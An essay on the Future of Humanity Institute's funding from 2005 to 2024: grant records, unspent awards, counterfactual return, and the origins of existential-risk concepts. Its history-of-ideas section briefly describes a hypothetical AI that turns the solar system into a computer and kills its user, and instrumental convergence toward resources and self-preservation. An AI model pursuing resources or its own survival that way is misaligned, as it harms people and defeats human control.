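# What funding Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute achieved, 2005–2024

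## The institute, its funders and what return means

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the Faculty of Philosophy at Oxford University. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study questions that most academics leave alone: what might end human civilisation, what new technologies could do to human life, and how to think well about such uncertain matters. Its first grant was for three years, but the institute lasted nearly nineteen. Its director wrote a bestseller on artificial intelligence (AI), its staff spoke before the United Nations and the British parliament, and it received the faculty's largest donation up to that time. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. A large part of that donation remained unspent, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers.

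FHI's seed money was a small portion of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom hired three researchers, and for the first few years they worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, with European Union money. A conference and an edited book on global catastrophes followed in 2008. By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down, and Bostrom had begun a book on threats to humanity's survival. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, started a programme on the governance of AI in 2017, and in 2018 opened the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two-year posts. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty froze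 FHI's hiring and fundraising, people left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

FHI's funders wanted different things. Martin saw the present century as "make or break" and wanted someone to take the long view. Amlin, a reinsurance company, wanted to know whether its industry creates a new risk by relying on the same few catastrophe models, and by 2015 the collaboration had produced a system for scoring that risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI. Amlin could therefore have been quite satisfied with research that a donor worried about human extinction would consider a low priority.

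From 2017, the most important funder was Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on giving away most of their wealth. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but made all its grants to FHI under the older name.

### What the donors hoped to protect

Open Philanthropy classed FHI under global catastrophic risks, and the institute's work centred on existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines this as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a form that is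 irremediably bad, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. The word "premature" matters because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe.

Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length could lie ahead. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would therefore save an expected 10⁸ (100 million) lives. This result depends on the assumptions that the value of lives simply adds up and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Donors who reject those assumptions will get a smaller figure.

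Taken at face value, this arithmetic would justify almost any grant to FHI, but it also implies that an institute that raised the risk by the same millionth of a percentage point would have lost 10⁸ lives in expectation. Nobody can observe a change that small in either direction, so the size of the stakes explains why people gave but doesn't help determine what their grants achieved.

### Hits-based giving

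Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016) explained Open Philanthropy's approach to risky grants eleven months before the organisation published its first large grant to FHI. Karnofsky and Tuna signed off on its grants at the time. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few very large successes will justify the whole. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough.

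Karnofsky's illustration compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. But a funder who makes ten independent grants of the second kind has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of preventing no deaths at all, without having made any mistake.

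This is why a grantee should not be judged by its typical output. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served to satisfy grant conditions. When Open Philanthropy (2017) set out its reasons for a grant to FHI, the official who investigated the grant named a single work, *Superintelligence*, as the institute's most significant output so far. The case for funding FHI depends much more on whether that book was a hit than on how many forgettable papers the institute also produced.

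The danger of this approach is that a funder who expects most grants to fail can explain away any failure. Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged in a footnote that survivorship bias might be at work, since nobody had counted the failed projects behind each success. He also noted that he had picked the examples for how large their effects were, not for whether those effects were good. Both cautions apply to FHI. It attracts retrospectives because it became famous, while a three-year project that ends on schedule usually gets none.

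Karnofsky also advised backing strong leaders with few or no strings attached, and did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. That may help funders find unusual opportunities, but it leaves later evaluators with little to check results against. The organisation has since become more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the 500-or-5,000 example but adds that the organisation's estimates probably err on the optimistic side, which can be a practical reason to choose safer grants. The organisation now tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs. The FHI of 2006 might have struggled to meet that standard, since it described its own research agenda as "opportunistic".

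### Return, and three ways to get it wrong

Return, in the sense that matters to a donor, is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the money, divided by the cost:

return = (V₁ − V₀) / C

V₁ is the value of the world with the grant, V₀ is its value without it, and C is the cost. The difference V₁ − V₀ is the counterfactual impact. C should count the money used, which for FHI differs from the amount announced.

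Most of the difficulty is in estimating V₀. If another funder would have paid anyway, a donor has only moved things forward a little, as Karnofsky warned. If a gifted researcher would have done similar work elsewhere, that work also belongs in V₀. For example, Bostrom defined existential risk in *Existential risks* (2002) while at Yale, three years before FHI existed, so FHI's donors cannot be credited with the original definition. They might be credited with the institute's later work to develop and spread the idea. V₀ also depends on which grant or donor one imagines removing. Without a particular grant, FHI might have continued at a smaller size, but without James Martin it might not have existed at all.

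In disputes over FHI, it is easy to confuse how large its effect was, whether the effect was good, and whether the last pounds of funding achieved as much as the first. *Superintelligence* had many readers, which is evidence that FHI's effect was large. But if some of those readers became more careful about AI and others hurried to build it, we cannot tell from the number of readers whether the effect was good or bad on balance.

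The difference between average return (what all the money achieved per pound) and marginal return (what the last pounds added) matters most to someone deciding whether to give more. On its 2017 grant page, Open Philanthropy attributed a substantial fraction of FHI's most impactful work to Bostrom himself. His own research already had funding, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance. The impact of further money might therefore "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the budget might produce much less than double the results.

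A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. An institute receives £2 million, and its director writes an important book worth 100 points on some scale of value. Without the money, he would have written it later at another university, and it would have been worth 70. Impressed, a donor gives another £8 million, which pays for junior researchers whose work adds 10 points that nobody else would have added.

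| | Cost | Value with the money | Value without it | Difference | Return per £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gift | £2m | 100 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| Second gift | £8m | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Both together | £10m | 110 | 70 | 40 | 4 |

Suppose the donors could have had 2 points per million from another cause. The institute as a whole returned much more than that, but the second gift returned less, so it was a mistake. Anyone who ignored V₀ would credit the institute with all 110 points and report a return of 11.

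These figures assume that the book did good. If it instead had a 60% chance of having done 30 points of good and a 40% chance of having done 30 points of harm, its expected contribution would fall from 30 points to 6. The return on the whole £10 million would fall from 4 to 1.6, below that of the other cause. At even odds, the book's expected contribution would be zero, however many people read it.

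### The evidence, and who produced it

No single source gives V₁, V₀ and C for FHI. What exists is a mixture of records, each useful for part of the calculation.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant records | Who gave money, when, and for what | Awards are not spending, and neither is a result |
| History of ideas | Who published a concept first | It cannot show who would have published it next |
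| Speeches, letters and policy papers | That an influential reader knew the work | The reader may have cited it for a decision already made |
| Publication and citation counts | How much FHI wrote and how far academics used it | A citation has no sign, and much of FHI's audience was outside universities |
| Career tracing | Where staff and scholars went next | Able people might have got there anyway |
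| Surveys | What people believe drew them into a field | Memory is unreliable, and respondents select themselves |
| Testimony | Motives and events that left no paper trail | Most witnesses have a stake in the story |
| Numerical estimates | How the pieces might add up | The result depends on guessed inputs |

No controlled comparison shows what would have happened if Bostrom had not received his grant. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), suggests comparing large foundations with government programmes that back similar projects more cautiously. Its author expects that tracking Open Philanthropy's own grants would take years, if not decades, and adds that the value of reducing existential risk may never be known. Coefficient Giving itself finds formal cost-effectiveness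 analysis of individual grants less informative when the goal is something like reducing the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism.

Other institutes are the closest thing to a comparison group, but they make poor controls. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, begun in 2012, had a similar purpose, but FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was instrumental in setting it up and was its founding executive director. Using the Cambridge centre to estimate what would have happened without FHI would count part of FHI's effect as part of the baseline.

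The people who know most about FHI mostly worked there or funded it, so these accounts of its history are not fully independent. Sandberg warns that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and its entry in Oxford's research archive (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) lists FHI as the publisher. FHI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant page before it went online. Ough is an outsider and reports criticism of Bostrom's management, but he relied heavily on interviews with former staff, and his magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy. The university answered his detailed questions with the short statement it had already issued.

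Their accounts are still useful, particularly where they concede something. Sandberg writes that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that many of its outside associates "contributed the lion's share of field building". He had little reason to say so unless he believed it, so a good part of what people now credit to FHI may belong in V₀.

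## What the grant records show about money given and money spent

FHI's cost, C in the formula for return, is hard to establish from the public record, which consists mainly of donors' announcements and one long footnote in Sandberg's history. Most of that record covers awards rather than spending.

### Income before Open Philanthropy

Sandberg gives these figures for the years before Open Philanthropy became the main funder. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

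| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–12 | £1.3m |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–14 | £1.2m |
| Private donor, supplement to that programme | 2012–14 | £225,000 |
| Amlin | 2013–16 | £0.9m |
| Other private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8m |
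| European Research Council | By 2017 | €2m |

The five amounts in pounds add up to £4,385,000, or about £400,000 a year over eleven years. FHI's whole income was higher, because this sum leaves out the European Union's money for ENHANCE, the human enhancement project of 2006 to 2008. Sandberg names the project but gives no amount, and FHI shared Oxford's part of it with another centre. The sum also leaves out money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity that was funding FHI by early 2017.

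Sandberg's percentages have the same gap. He attributes 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors, which leaves nothing for the European Union or the Future of Life Institute. He seems to have left out research grants like these. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), academic grants made up most of FHI's income by then, and it was taking in and spending about £1 million a year.

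Sandberg rounds his figures and cites no accounts for the Martin School or Amlin figures. An error of about £100,000 in any figure would matter little here because the later grants are much larger.

The early money was also harder to use well. Sandberg quotes a complaint from the time that, without unrestricted money, the institute had to pursue academic grants, and that private donors might hold the resulting papers against it. A donor with no interest in insurance could leave Amlin's £0.9 million and the research it funded out of the calculation. The donor would then have to decide how much of FHI's other work Amlin had indirectly supported.

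Despite these gaps, the records show that Open Philanthropy made its first grant in 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* came out. Any credit donors deserve for the book therefore belongs to the Martin School and the other early funders, who gave much less than Open Philanthropy later did.

### Open Philanthropy's eight grants

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants under FHI's name. A DPhil is an Oxford doctorate.

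| Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | September 2016 | $115,652 |
| General support | March 2017 | $1,995,425 |
| Work on global catastrophic risks | July 2018 | $12,250,810 |
| New DPhil positions | 2020 | $939,263 |
| Research Scholars Programme | May 2020 | $1,586,224 |
| Research Scholars Programme and similar posts | 2021 | $3,121,861 |
| Survey of economists | August 2021 | $30,000 |
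| Administration and operations | Undated | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$20,439,235** |

The date of the survey grant comes from a copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*.

In 2017, before the large award of 2018, FHI received a general support grant of £1,620,452. It planned to put £1 million of this, more than 60%, into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. Open Philanthropy thought that reserves of a little over a year's spending would let FHI offer people jobs without waiting to hear about other grants. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the extra reserves had been useful. If FHI never needed to draw on them, that £1 million also counts as unspent.

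Adding up the table's entries could count some money twice. The 2018 award already covered research scholars and doctoral students, and Open Philanthropy describes both 2020 grants as following on from it. If the 2018 entry also includes the 2020 grants, the sum would be about $2.5 million too high.

The 2020 grants are almost certainly additional to the 2018 award, which Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy gave together. An older version of the entry, from Good Ventures, lists commitments of $12,066,809.93 as of September 2019. Open Philanthropy's own entry, last updated in January 2021, lists $12,250,810. The increase of about $184,000 is far too small to include the DPhil grant of $939,263, let alone the scholars' grants.

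The first two grants may also overlap, by a smaller amount. Open Philanthropy wrote that its general support "conceptually encompasses" the earlier biosecurity grant, which paid for FHI to hire the researcher Piers Millett. This probably means only that the same reasoning justified both grants. If the larger figure does include the smaller, the total is $115,652 too high, an error of about half a percent.

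### Grants under other names

Some money reached FHI's researchers through grants to other organisations. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £323,646 ($429,770) for research on the global politics of AI, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe was to lead at FHI. This grant is listed under the university's name, so a search for FHI misses it. Open Philanthropy had earlier given Yale $299,320 for the same line of work, when Dafoe worked there but planned to do part of the research at FHI. The Oxford grant clearly belongs in the cost of FHI's research, but it is unclear how much of the Yale grant does.

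The office grants are harder to apportion. Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $776,271 to Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism for a new office that the centre would share with FHI and two other organisations. In December 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*, a further £1.5 million ($1,835,390) went to Effective Ventures, a charity that houses effective altruist projects, for FHI's office space in Oxford. FHI's office therefore had its own funding, but several other organisations used the space. Ough reports that FHI's headcount had already fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022, so much of the benefit must have gone to the other organisations.

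Effective Ventures later received two more grants for office space in Oxford, one of £244,000 and one of $500,000. Open Philanthropy does not mention FHI in its description of either grant, so neither belongs in FHI's total.

The grant for administration also went through Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that an outside charity could pay for administrative help when the faculty had limited FHI's fundraising and hiring.

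### What the 2018 award promised

The large award had several parts, and people quote different parts as its size. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a donation of "up to £13.3 million", with £6 million committed at the start and the rest set aside for recruiting staff. By September 2019 the maximum was £13,328,434. It later rose by £100,000 to £13,428,434, the figure in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*.

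The $12,250,810 in the grants table is the amount the funder had committed. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly £9.4 million, so about £4 million of the £13.3 million maximum remained conditional on hiring. It is therefore wrong to say that FHI received £13.3 million in 2018. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a figure of "over $20 million", which covers all of Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI up to July 2022 and matches the total in the table.

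Adding the separate 2020 grants to the amount committed, rather than to the £13.4 million, also avoids possible double counting. If some of the conditional £4 million ended up paying for scholars or doctoral students under those grants, the £13.4 million would already include that money.

Open Philanthropy intended the award to last three years and to support work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy (FHI's name for the study of how present decisions affect humanity's long-run future). The largest parts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which became the Research Scholars Programme, and for keeping and recruiting people in biosecurity and AI governance. The award would fund the scholars' programme until 2021 and pay in full for the studies of up to eight graduate students.

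Nearly everything on this list depended on employing people. If hiring stopped, FHI could not have switched to buying equipment, as a laboratory might. The funder tied the later payments to recruitment, which limited how much it would pay if recruitment failed. But this condition did not protect the £6 million the funder had committed at the start, or money it released for posts that then fell vacant.

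Recruitment seems to have gone reasonably well at first, judging by the updates to the entry. The initial £6 million was worth about $7.8 million, and the total committed had reached $12.1 million by September 2019. If Open Philanthropy applied its condition strictly, FHI must have filled, or been about to fill, a good number of posts in that first year. Over the next sixteen months, commitments rose by only $184,000.

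### How much FHI could not spend

Sandberg writes that "a large part of this grant would remain unspent". He attributes this to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and its later freeze on all hiring. Neither he nor Open Philanthropy gives the unspent amount. A search for other records turned up no figure, and nothing to show whether the money went back to the funder, went to another purpose or stayed with Oxford.

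The dates suggest that the freeze was only part of the problem. Three years from July 2018 would have ended in the summer of 2021. According to Ough, the freeze began in late 2020, so it covered less than a year of the planned period, and the two sides occasionally negotiated exceptions to it. Two-year posts that began late would have carried some spending past 2021, so the freeze could still have blocked more spending than that short overlap suggests. But if a large part of the award was left over, slow hiring before the freeze probably accounts for some of it, as Sandberg's mention of administrative capacity implies.

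A rough check on spending supports him. Open Philanthropy awarded FHI nearly £16 million from March 2017 onwards. To use it all before closing in April 2024, FHI would have had to spend about £2.2 million of it a year, more than twice its total annual spending in early 2017, in addition to any money from other funders. It may well have spent that much at its peak, when it had about 40 staff. But it could hardly have kept up that average for seven years, since in the last two it had no more staff than in 2017.

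A table of grants would not include money that FHI was offered but never received. During the first wave of Covid-19, the researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world, to warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen. The funder lost little, but the world lost whatever good the expanded forecasts would have done.

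Other parts of the budget may have been too small. A forum user called barkbellowroar went through Effective Ventures' accounts and reported an overspend on office costs under the heading of FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research group. If that reading is right, donors were covering a shortfall in office costs while money meant for staff went unspent.

### Why it matters where the money went

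The cost of the unspent funds to the donor depends on what happened to them. Suppose £4 million was left over and the donor could have earned 5% a year on it.

If the donor promised the £4 million but never paid it, it loses mainly staff time, plus any good grants it turned down because it had set the money aside. If it paid the money and got it back five years later without interest, it also loses about £1.1 million in investment returns, assuming 5% a year (4 × 1.05⁵ − 4). The delay could do more harm than this if good projects needed the money sooner. In either case, the donor can still give the £4 million to something else.

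If the money stays in a university account that nobody can use, the donor loses the full £4 million as well as the returns. If Oxford spends it on other research, the loss is somewhere in between. A donor who considers that research half as valuable as what FHI would have done has in effect lost £2 million.

The public record does not show which of these happened. Open Philanthropy's entry is still $12,250,810. That would be weak evidence against a refund if Open Philanthropy reduced its entries whenever grantees returned money, but it does not say that it does. Open Philanthropy also lists a grant of $5,423,018 to Oxford for an AI Governance Initiative, but nothing in the listing connects this grant to any money left over from FHI.

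### The scholars' grant of 2021

The hardest award to explain is the $3,121,861 for early-career researchers, to be paid through the university over two years. It was almost twice the size of the May 2020 scholars' grant and came after the faculty had stopped FHI from taking on new staff or scholars.

Open Philanthropy justifies the grant only briefly. The grant followed the support of May 2020, and a committee saw its "basic pros and cons" much as it had in earlier write-ups. The members set the amount by combining their judgments. Open Philanthropy does not mention the freeze, which had surely changed the balance of those pros and cons.

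A funder might have had sensible reasons to go ahead. The 2018 award covered the programme only until 2021, and scholars held two-year posts, so those already in Oxford may have needed salaries beyond that date. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* describes the 2020 money as funding to hire future scholars, some of whom could have arrived before the freeze. The committee may also have expected the freeze to be short, since the faculty sometimes made exceptions, and wanted the money ready for when recruitment reopened.

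Still, paying the existing scholars would not obviously require twice as much as the previous grant. The committee may have followed its earlier reasoning without giving enough weight to what had changed at Oxford. Open Philanthropy soon learned of FHI's difficulties, as Ough reports that the institute asked it to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. He gives no exact date for the request, so it is unclear whether the committee knew about the problem when it set the amount.

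The university may not have received all of this money. Open Philanthropy's published figures are for grants it recommended, and the faculty had restricted fundraising as well as hiring. Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme, resigned in August 2021. A two-year grant made that year would still have had most of its term to run, and no new scholars could arrive without special permission. It is quite possible that much of this grant went unspent, like the part of the 2018 award that Sandberg describes.

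### A cost for later estimates

The figures below add up the known awards in pounds, not adjusted for inflation. They exclude any share of the offices or of Dafoe's grant at Yale.

| Source | Awarded |
|---|---|
| Martin School, Amlin and private donors | £4.4m |
| Future of Life Institute | £1.2m |
| European Research Council | £1.5m |
| Open Philanthropy, eight grants to FHI | £15.9m |
| Open Philanthropy, gift to Oxford for Dafoe's research | £0.3m |
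| Survival and Flourishing Fund | £0.2m |
| **Total** | **£23.5m** |

The last donor, a fund that supports work on humanity's long-term survival, gave nearly $250,000, according to the EA Forum. The conversions from dollars and euros use approximate exchange rates. The total is too low because it omits the unknown sums from ENHANCE and the Leverhulme Trust. It also isn't adjusted for inflation, so it understates what the early gifts were worth.

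Estimating FHI's spending from its awards requires a guess about how much it left unspent. If it left a quarter of the £9.4 million committed in 2018 unspent and used everything else, it spent about £21 million. If it left three quarters of that money and all of the 2021 scholars' grant unspent, it spent about £14 million. If it left half of each unspent, it spent roughly £18 million, which is a reasonable central estimate but not an audited figure.

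This uncertainty is tolerable when judging FHI as a whole. Dividing the same achievements by £14 million instead of £21 million makes the average return 50% higher, but concluding that *Superintelligence* did harm rather than good could make the return negative.

The unspent money matters more for estimating what extra funding would have achieved. In 2008, another £200,000 could have freed FHI's few researchers from work they did only to satisfy a grant. By 2021, the institute had more money than the faculty would let it use, so another £200,000 for salaries might have achieved nothing.

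## Whether the main existential-risk concepts would have appeared anyway

Sandberg counts the concepts "originally invented at FHI" among the most striking parts of the institute's legacy. He names a dozen and says many are now almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. If he is right, the early donors got a lot for about £400,000 a year. But if the concepts already existed, or others were about to think of them, most of their value belongs in V₀, the value of the world without the money.

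The history of the main existential-risk concepts can partly answer whether they would have appeared without FHI. Publication dates show whether a concept is older than the institute's funding, and similar work by other people suggests that it might have appeared anyway. It also matters who popularized a concept, because FHI could have popularized ideas it did not invent.

The table covers five concepts from Sandberg's list and four that he discusses elsewhere in his history. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote the paper behind each.

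| Concept | Meaning | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A risk of extinction, or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential | 2002 |
| Differential technological development | Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers | 2002 |
| Astronomical waste | The value lost while humanity delays settling the universe | 2003 |
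| Anthropic shadow | A bias in the record of past catastrophes, because the worst ones leave nobody to observe them | 2010 |
| Information hazard | A risk of harm from spreading true information | 2011 |
| Orthogonality thesis | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | 2012 |
| Instrumental convergence thesis | Very different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and its own survival | 2012 |
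| Unilateralist's curse | If any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, harmful projects go ahead too often | 2016 |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | At some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it coordinates globally | 2019 |

### Ideas older than the institute

In his notes, Sandberg dates three of his twelve concepts to before FHI opened in 2005. He gives 2002 for existential risk and differential technological development, and he calls the 2003 paper on astronomical waste "pre-FHI".

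At least three more are older than FHI in substance. Sandberg cites a 2006 article for "singleton", but Bostrom had already used the word in 2002 for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government. Whole brain emulation is a more exact name for "uploading" a mind to a computer, which the economist Robin Hanson wrote about in 1994. Exploratory engineering, the use of known physics to work out what future machines could do, was the speciality of Eric Drexler, who published *Nanosystems* in 1992 and joined FHI in 2011. Half the list is therefore older than the institute. Sandberg could fairly say that people who later worked at FHI had invented much of it, but FHI's donors did not fund that work.

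Bostrom presented his ideas on existential risk in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation focused mainly on nanotechnology. He then posted a longer version and asked for comments. He introduced the subject in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* as "what I call 'existential risks'", so he was claiming only the term, not the worry behind it.

That worry was much older. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020), a history of the idea of human extinction, traces it to the Enlightenment. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell wrote about what a nuclear war would take from people not yet born. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller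 war. John Leslie later wrote a whole book on the science and ethics of human extinction, *The End of the World* (1996), which Bostrom called excellent and cited repeatedly.

Bostrom's own contribution was to classify risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. This puts a permanent worldwide tyranny in the same class as a large asteroid, although people would survive the tyranny. The Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, published *Our Final Century* in 2003, and the American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe* in 2004, so the subject was reaching general readers before FHI existed and would probably have kept doing so. It is less clear that anyone else would have grouped extinction with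 the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but Bostrom had done that without FHI's money.

Differential technological development also dates from the 2002 paper. Bostrom argued that nobody can enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial value, but people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves. Drexler had already written about such defences in the 1980s, calling them an "active shield", so Bostrom was generalising a point familiar to people who worried about nanotechnology.

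The principle leaves open which technologies are dangerous. In 2002, Bostrom used it to argue for developing superintelligence early, because superintelligence could help with other risks and humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Someone more worried about AI could use the same principle to argue for delay. FHI's later work included a 2022 paper by Sandberg, Allan Dafoe and others that developed the principle as a tool for governing innovation.

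Astronomical waste has a close forerunner in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, which Ćirković wrote at an observatory in Belgrade. The paper argued that cosmology could become a practical matter surprisingly soon if humanity wants to make the most of its potential. *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (Walker 2002) announced it and Bostrom's paper in June 2002 as the first two in an online symposium. Ćirković and Bostrom had already published a paper together in 2000, so this is not a clear case of independent discovery.

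Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, cites an estimate from Ćirković's paper that humanity loses 10⁴⁶ potential lives for every century it delays settling its part of the universe. He thought that this assumed too much about future technology, and made a more cautious estimate:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars.
- A computer built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second.
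- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ lives at any one time, so a century's delay means losing roughly that many. Even counting only biological humans, with 10¹⁰ around each star, the loss is more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, although the argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the total, while a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of ever reaching them would lose a hundredth. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom added this step from speed to safety. The British Academy funded that work through a postdoctoral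 award, so FHI's donors deserve no credit for it.

### Ideas that other people were already using

The four concepts from 2010 to 2012 date from FHI's own years, but all of them had forerunners.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the anthropic shadow. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of 10,000 planets like Earth. Only 500 of the 5,000 planets it strikes still have anyone alive to study the past, while the other 5,000 all have observers. Of the 5,500 planets with observers, only 500, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their records. Observers who estimated the catastrophe's rate from this figure alone would badly underestimate the true rate of 50%.

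The reasoning behind this is older than FHI. The physicist Brandon Carter used it in 1983 to argue about how likely evolution is to produce observers, and Bostrom published a book on such selection effects in 2002. In his paper on existential risks that year, Bostrom asked whether humanity's long survival shows that natural risks are small, and wrote that answering would require a part of the methodology that did not yet exist. He published a short paper with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2005, and in 2010 Bostrom, Ćirković and Sandberg extended the idea to a wider set of catastrophes. This is reasonably good evidence that FHI made a difference, because Bostrom had described the gap before the institute existed and then helped to fill it with a colleague it employed. Somebody else might have done it later, but few people were working on the problem.

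The case that the concept of information hazards depended on the institute is weaker, because scientists had been acting on the idea for decades. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives three examples. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could lead to a bomb, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules. In the early 2000s a group of journals agreed to screen papers for results that were especially easy to misuse. Biologists called this the problem of dual-use research.

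Bostrom's 2011 paper "Information Hazards" gave a general name to the problem of true information that can cause harm, and classified its forms. The name lets people compare the danger of releasing a virus genome with that of releasing, say, a state secret. FHI's biosecurity researchers later applied his work to biotechnology. But biologists would have kept arguing about dangerous papers without Bostrom's work.

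Sandberg makes only a modest claim about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, writing that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community". This implies that the discussions came first. The mathematician I. J. Good had warned in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would design still better machines, and that people would need to keep it under control. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

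This example already contains both theses. The machine's intelligence does not make it care about people, and its harmless goal gives it a reason to seize matter. Bostrom referred readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 work on "friendly AI". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The idea of instrumental convergence had therefore appeared in print, outside FHI, four years before Bostrom named it. Bostrom's 2012 paper did not create these ideas, but it was valuable because it stated the arguments more clearly and in an academic journal that philosophers could cite.

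### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is the best candidate for a concept that FHI originated. The worry behind it, that one person can spoil things for everyone, is familiar. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from 1859, when many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia but it took only one wealthy landowner to do it. A formal treatment shows how large the problem is and what reduces it.

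Suppose that a project would do harm, and that five actors can each start it without the others. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the project to be good, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 41%. In general, for N actors who each have a probability p of making the mistake:

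P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table compares this with what happens if the same actors hold a majority vote and respect the result.

| Actors | Harmful project goes ahead if each decides alone | If a majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

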